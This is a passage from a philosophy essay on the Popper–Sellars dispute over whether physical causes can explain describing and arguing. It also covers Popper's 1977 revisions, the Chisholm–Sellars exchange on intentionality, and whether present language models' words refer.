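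The sentences about sleep give less support to interactionism. "Owing money keeps me awake" has the same form as "Drinking coffee keeps me awake", but a debt does not act on the nerves as caffeine does, and nobody concludes that it must be a non-physical thing that acts on them in some other way. They show that English speakers readily treat thoughts as causes, but their grammar does not show whether those causes are physical.

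Popper then returns to the parade and asks whether one could consist of one division, three battalions and two batteries. That might offend military usage, he says, but it seems to be acceptable English, and even soldiers may say that a division attacked a battalion. If divisions and battalions can appear side by side, perhaps the child's mistake was not a category mistake. But Popper's example differs from Ryle's because its three battalions do not belong to the division they march with. Ryle's child expected to see a division in addition to its own battalions, and so was counting a whole alongside its parts.

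That diagnosis needs no theory of categories. It also shows that a dualist makes the child's mistake only if a mind is made up of behaviour and dispositions, as a division is made up of battalions. Popper's question about the station-master was whether there is a belief in addition to the belief-like behaviour. Ryle's comparison counts against Popper only if we already assume that there is not.

Popper is less successful with Ryle's other famous example, which he discusses in a footnote. A foreigner who has been around the colleges asks where the university is, and Popper suggests that the foreigner wants to see a university building, such as the Senate House in London. But Ryle's foreigner has already visited the administrative offices, the nearest thing to a Senate House, and is still asking. Popper also commends a short article on categories by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who had pointed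 out that a strict test would put even "chair" and "table" in different categories, because "The seat of the chair is hard" makes sense and "The seat of the table is hard" does not.

### Can physical causes explain describing and arguing?

Popper's reply leaves the main disagreement, about causal reducibility, unresolved. Popper and Sellars both reject logical reducibility, and they agree that its failure does not prove dualism. Popper repeats, without defending it again, his thesis that "no causal physical theory" of describing and arguing is possible. Sellars had found the opposite view reasonable without arguing for it, and his note only refers readers to the *Methodos* paper. Popper's reply cites nothing by Sellars except the note.

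The defence therefore has to come from the 1953 paper, where Popper takes a long step in a single sentence, from "no causal realization of the name-relation" to no causal theory of describing. In a parenthesis he says that the same holds for all abstract relations, even the simplest one-one relation. In a cloakroom with one numbered ticket for every coat, the one-one relation between tickets and coats is abstract, and no chain of causes is identical with it. Yet physical causes might explain everything that happens there, including how each coat came to have its ticket. Naming might be like that too. Popper would answer that naming, unlike matching tickets to coats, requires knowledge and intention. But then he has to show that physical causes cannot account for these, and his remark about abstract relations does not help him do so.

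In 1955 Popper recasts his arguments as concerning "the possible scope of deductive physical theories". A deductive theory explains an event by deriving a statement of it from laws and statements of the earlier conditions. Suppose a physiologist wants to derive the statement that Peter described a cat, starting from premises about his nerves. She needs a definition or a law that connects "described" with the vocabulary of physiology. Both men agree that there is no such definition. A law might state that whenever a person's brain is in a certain condition, that person is describing a cat.

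If Popper insists on a definition, his thesis depends on definability after all. If he allows laws, definability is as irrelevant as he says, but he must then give a reason for thinking that no such laws exist. He comes closest to giving one in the 1953 paper, where he claims that two people may speak indistinguishably although only one of them is describing. But that claim is about their outward behaviour, and their brains might still differ.

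If the physiologist derived only the movements of Peter's lips and tongue as he says, "The cat is on the mat," Popper would say that she had not yet explained Peter's describing the cat. Sellars could reply that "he described the cat" classifies the sounds by their role in the language and adds no further event for her to explain. Sellars's theory of meaning does bear on Popper's thesis here, but unfortunately neither of them wrote about the connection.

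Popper had a second defence, which that theory does not address. According to section 6 of the 1953 paper, a person who speaks up because he has grasped a contradiction starts a chain of physical events that has no sufficient physical cause. If so, the physiologist could not always derive even the movements of the lips. Whether she could depends on what happens in brains, and neither man offered evidence about that.

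Sellars seems never to have published a rejoinder. *Abbreviations*, a list of his works and philosophical correspondence, includes the 1954 note and his replies to Quine, Putnam, Dennett and several others, but no answer to Popper and no letters between them. In 1957 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* covered the exchange in *Wilfrid Sellars. Mind, meaning, and behavior*, a joint review of six items. These included a two-page discussion by Silvio Ceccato, printed directly after Sellars's paper in *Methodos*. The publisher's record gives no reviewer's name and no abstract, so the reviewer's identity and view of the dispute remain unclear.

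## What Popper and Sellars did with the question after 1955

Popper reprinted both papers as neighbouring chapters of *Conjectures and Refutations* in 1963. He returned to their subject in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. In his chapter on physicalism, *Materialism Criticized*, he repeats that physicalists cannot account for describing and arguing, and refers readers to the 1953 paper. But he no longer distinguishes these two higher functions in the same way.

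### Truth and validity in place of intention

In 1953 Popper held that a person describes something only if he speaks about it intentionally. In 1977 he distinguished describing by its statements, which can be true or false, and arguing by its arguments, which can be valid or invalid. His 1977 comments on the four functions of language never mention intention.

One of the old examples, the thermograph, passes the new test. A thermograph is a thermometer that records its own readings, usually as a line on a paper drum. In 1953 Popper had attributed any description a thermometer gave, even a written one, to its maker. Now he places the thermograph in a "lower half" of the descriptive function, because "it describes the truth unless it breaks down". He also puts honeybees there, since their dances convey facts, but he suspects that they aren't capable of the abstraction a false description requires.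 He adds in a footnote that neither bees nor instruments seem to lie, although the maker of a thermograph may use it to misinform us.

Popper makes this concession in a parenthesis, but it conflicts with his claim on the same page that physicalists can explain only expressing and signalling. If an instrument without intentions can do even the lower part of describing, then physical causes explain some describing. He would have to limit his claim to the upper part, where a speaker can say something false.

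If the thermograph's pen jams and draws a line at 15 degrees through a frosty night, the line is wrong only because people use it as a record of the temperature. The machine that said "Mike" to the wrong cat raised the same difficulty. The standard of correctness still seems to come from people and their purposes, so Popper may have needed intention more than his new wording suggests.

Popper also gives a new explanation of his opponents' mistake. He says that a physicalist who explains an utterance by its causes treats it as a symptom of the speaker's state, while a behaviourist treats it as a way of affecting other people, so neither can tell rational argument from propaganda or intimidation. In support, he cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had stressed that people can respond to any situation in an almost endless variety of ways, and that a description may have little to do with the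 situation in which someone utters it.

These are fair points against behaviourists who treat words as responses to whatever is in front of the speaker, but they are weaker against physicalists in general. Suppose an optician explains that a witness said the traffic light was red because light of a certain wavelength reached a healthy pair of eyes. The optician has given both the causes of the statement and a reason to think it true.

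### One cloud and three descriptions

By 1977 the most influential form of physicalism was the identity theory, the view that mental processes are brain processes. Popper explains it with a comparison from the philosopher U. T. Place. A cloud looks like a white surface from outside and like a dull fog from inside, and a physicist describes it as a region full of water drops. Popper accepts that "all the descriptions are descriptions of the same real thing".

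That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1.31 of the 1953 paper, where Popper inferred from a failure of translation that physics and psychology deal with different kinds of facts. "It was grey and dull in there" does not translate into a statement about water drops either. Popper could say that there are different kinds of facts about the same cloud, but an identity theorist can accept that, because it does not require a second kind of thing.

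Popper does not use the translation argument against the identity theory, which he calls perfectly consistent and says may be true. He sets aside the difficulties about the word "identical" and objects to the principle that the physical world is closed, meaning that physical processes have entirely physical explanations. He says that a theory positing only a "very close association" between mind and brain would be just as mistaken if it kept that principle. This is the question of causal reducibility that the exchange in *Analysis* had left open.

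Popper's new argument comes from biology. Natural selection favours things for their physical effects. If the physical world is closed, the physical properties of a brain process account for all its effects. Selection can then explain why such processes evolved, but not why any of them are mental.

McMullin, in a thesis on artificial intelligence, reconstructs this argument and finds a hidden assumption that the features that make a brain process useful have nothing to do with the features that make it mental. He adapts an example from Jerry Fodor. Suppose scientists identify a certain brain state with the belief that it will rain, then find that it makes people say "there aren't any aardvarks any more". They would drop the identification. A state must have roughly the right effects to count as that belief, and natural selection can favour those same effects. I think this is a good answer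 for beliefs. It is weaker for the feel of pain, because it is much less clear that a state's effects are what make it painful.

### Validity and the computer

In section 18 of the book, Popper calls radical materialism, the view that there are no mental processes at all, "certainly a selfconsistent position". He says it was adequate to the universe before life and consciousness appeared. In 1953 he had accused physicalists of unintentionally arguing that arguments do not exist. He keeps part of this objection in section 21, where he still calls materialism self-defeating. He now means that it may be consistent, and even true, but that its supporters have no right to claim that rational argument supports it.

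He starts from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1932 that if his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, the laws of chemistry determined them and not the laws of logic. Haldane retracted the argument in 1954, and Popper agrees that it fails as it stands, because a computer obeys the laws of physics and can still work in full accordance with logic. Popper's repaired version is a dialogue between an interactionist and a physicalist. Its main steps are these:

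1. Anyone who claims that argument supports his view must distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones.
2. Brains and computers make mistakes, so validity cannot be whatever they happen to do.
3. It cannot be whatever logic books contain or logicians accept, since books have errors in them and logicians accept the principles because they are valid.
4. It cannot be usefulness, since a valid inference can lead from a useful premise to a useless conclusion such as "All tables are tables".
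5. So the standards of validity are abstract, and a physicalist, who believes only in physical things, cannot appeal to them.

Here Popper takes up the problem of error, which he had passed over when he discussed naming in 1953. Steps 2 to 4 are effective against anyone who tries to define validity as a pattern of behaviour. Step 5 is doubtful, because a person can hold both that physical causes explain everything that happens and that seven is a prime number, without thinking that being prime makes anything happen. He can say the same about validity. Sellars could offer him another reply, that to call an inference valid is partly to say how people ought to reason.

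Popper answers that logical standards do make things happen. Two computers with quite different parts may follow the same logic, while two others may be identical except for a tiny fault that makes one of them unreliable. He argues that the good computers share conformity to logic, which is not a physical property but is useful and so has physical effects. But a pendulum clock and a quartz watch also have little in common except that they keep good time, and nobody thinks that good timekeeping helps the weights or the battery move the hands.

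Popper also returns to the 1953 example of a person who acts because he has noticed a contradiction, this time using a historical case. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic contained a contradiction for years before anybody noticed it. When Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it, Frege was badly shaken and wrote that arithmetic was tottering. This case improves on the earlier example because a contradiction that nobody has noticed cannot be a state of anybody's brain. Popper concludes that an abstract fact changed the physical world through Frege's mind.

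McMullin replies with the example of a theorem-proving machine. Popper would deny that it has a mind, yet it too deals with theorems that nobody has proved. If the axioms are consistent and a theorem follows from them, the machine cannot disprove the theorem any more than a mathematician can, and its circuits explain every line it prints. So the fact that logic constrained what Frege could prove does not show that anything non-physical acted on him.

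Later in the book Popper asks whether computers can think, and answers "without hesitation that they cannot", despite his "unbounded respect" for Turing. As Popper recalls, Turing had challenged people to specify any way in which a man is superior to a computer, and promised to build a computer that would refute them. Popper advises against taking up the challenge, because a sufficiently precise specification would tell a programmer what to do. He had already conceded this in paragraph 4.21 of the 1953 paper. But in 1953 he had denied that machines have intentions, and now he predicts that nobody will build an electronic computer with "conscious subjective experience". McMullin objects that Popper needs but lacks a way to tell a real mind from the mere appearance of one.

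### Whether words or thoughts come first

Sellars pursued the question of aboutness in a correspondence with the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, published in 1958 as "Intentionality and the Mental". As Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality*, the two agreed that talk about thoughts does not reduce to talk about behaviour. But Chisholm wanted to explain the meaning of words by the aboutness of thoughts. He restated this view in *The Primacy of the Intentional* in 1984, using the example of the German word "Pferd", which he said refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses. Sellars held instead that we model our talk of thoughts on our talk of what words mean.

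The claim in the 1954 note that semantical statements do not describe depends on whether Chisholm or Sellars is right. If Chisholm is right, "'Pferd' means horse" is short for a description of what German speakers use the word to express. That description mentions thoughts about horses, so aboutness is part of what we describe, and Sellars had granted that dualism would then follow. If Sellars is right, the statement uses "horse" as a sample, as with "es regnet", and does not mention thoughts. He can then explain thoughts in the same way.

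Chisholm's best point is that words have no meaning of their own. *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (Rosenthal 2025) quotes a letter in which he writes that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but that nothing would be about anything if thoughts were not about things. If cracks in dried mud happened to spell "Pferd", they would not refer to horses, because nobody made them to express a thought.

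Sellars could accept most of this. Marras, in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, explains that Sellars's claim concerns the order in which we form our concepts, not the order in which things exist. Thoughts come before speech and cause it, but people get the concept of a thought from the concept of meaningful speech. Sellars illustrated this in 1956 with a story about imaginary ancestors who have thoughts, express them, and can say what one another's remarks mean, but have no idea that thoughts exist. To explain why people say what they do, they suppose that something inside a speaker causes the remark "It is raining". They can describe this inner cause only by the remark it produces, so they call it an "it's-raining" state. They assume that it resembles the remark in meaning, though not in sound.

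His best point is that having thoughts does not give anyone the concept of a thought. People digested food long before they had the concept of an enzyme. One might object that we are conscious of our thoughts but not of our enzymes. Rosenthal, who defends Sellars, answers that to be aware of a thought as the thought that it is raining, a person must already be able to classify it by its content. Such awareness depends on that ability and does not explain where it came from.

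In Sellars's story, the ancestors must understand remarks without any notion of what speakers have in mind. They could still do a good deal, such as noticing that a parrot says "It is raining" but never brings in the washing, and that it will say "It is dry" a moment later without any sign of trouble. But the philosopher Paul Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of the effect he intends to have on his hearer. If Grice was right, the ancestors could not fully understand a remark until they had the concept of an intention, and Sellars would have the order of concepts wrong. Rosenthal acknowledges that the two accounts conflict and defends Sellars's.

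The story also raises an internal problem for the 1954 claim. The ancestors introduce thoughts to explain why people speak, much as physicists introduced molecules to explain the behaviour of gases. Someone who says that a molecule struck the wall of a flask is describing what happened. It is natural to say that someone who explains a remark by the thought that caused it is also describing what happened.

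Sellars's later formulation, in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), fits this better. It treats a statement of meaning as a way of classifying an expression by what it does. To say that the German word "und" means "and" is to group it with words that do the job "and" does in English. Classifying is usually a kind of describing. A chess player who learns that the carved elephant in an unfamiliar set is a bishop has learned something true about the piece. This view also makes Popper's example of the lecture about probability easier to handle, since to say what a lecture was about is to classify it.

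The comparison with obligation still holds in a weaker form, because the rules for how the elephant may move make it a bishop, even if a clumsy beginner moves it otherwise. Dualism does not follow if semantical statements describe in this way, since a bishop is not a piece of wood with something non-physical added.

All of this leaves open whether physical causes explain what speakers do. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), which appeared in the same volume as the letters, Herbert Feigl separated that question from the question of whether scientists can introduce mental concepts on the basis of physical observations. His distinction is close to Sellars's distinction between causal and logical reducibility. Feigl thought that only evidence could settle the causal question. He imagined billiard balls that move according to the laws of mechanics until a boy begins to push one now and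 then. After that, the laws and the balls' starting positions are no longer enough to predict their movements. If minds act on brains as the boy acts on the balls, physiologists should in principle be able to find where their predictions fail.

Feigl expected them to find no such places, but he did not think interactionism was meaningless. Sellars had not ruled out something similar for sensations either. He and the psychologist Paul Meehl had worked out, without endorsing it, a theory in which the laws that explain lifeless matter would not be enough to explain creatures that feel. Popper's claim about the person who grasps a contradiction is open to the same kind of test.

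### Machines that describe and prove

Present AI systems describe photographs and write mathematical proofs that other programs check step by step. By the tests of 1977, this looks like describing and arguing. The descriptions are true or false, and the systems can also produce a false one on request, so they do not belong with the bee and the thermograph. The proofs are valid, but validity alone is not enough for arguing, since someone could produce a valid proof by throwing dice. The systems' ability to find a faulty step and replace it is more relevant. None of this performance counts under the 1953 test, which depends on whether the systems have intentions. Popper seems to have thought that the two tests marked the same boundary, but they now give different results.

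*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, poses a different challenge to the argument about "Mike". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer to things even if the model has only ever received text, because the words have a history that leads back through human speakers to those things. A schoolboy who has read one muddled sentence about Thales can talk about Thales for the same reason. On this view, the history of a name helps to settle which cat it names, and no onlooker has to pick out the ends of a causal chain. But Saul Kripke, who made this account of names famous, added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people he got it from. If Kripke was right, Popper can still ask whether a language model has any such intention. Sellars, who in 1953 had allowed that a computing machine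 might have "thoughts" about an aeroplane, would look instead at how the model uses the name, including what it infers from sentences containing the name and whether it corrects itself when it has confused one Thales with another.
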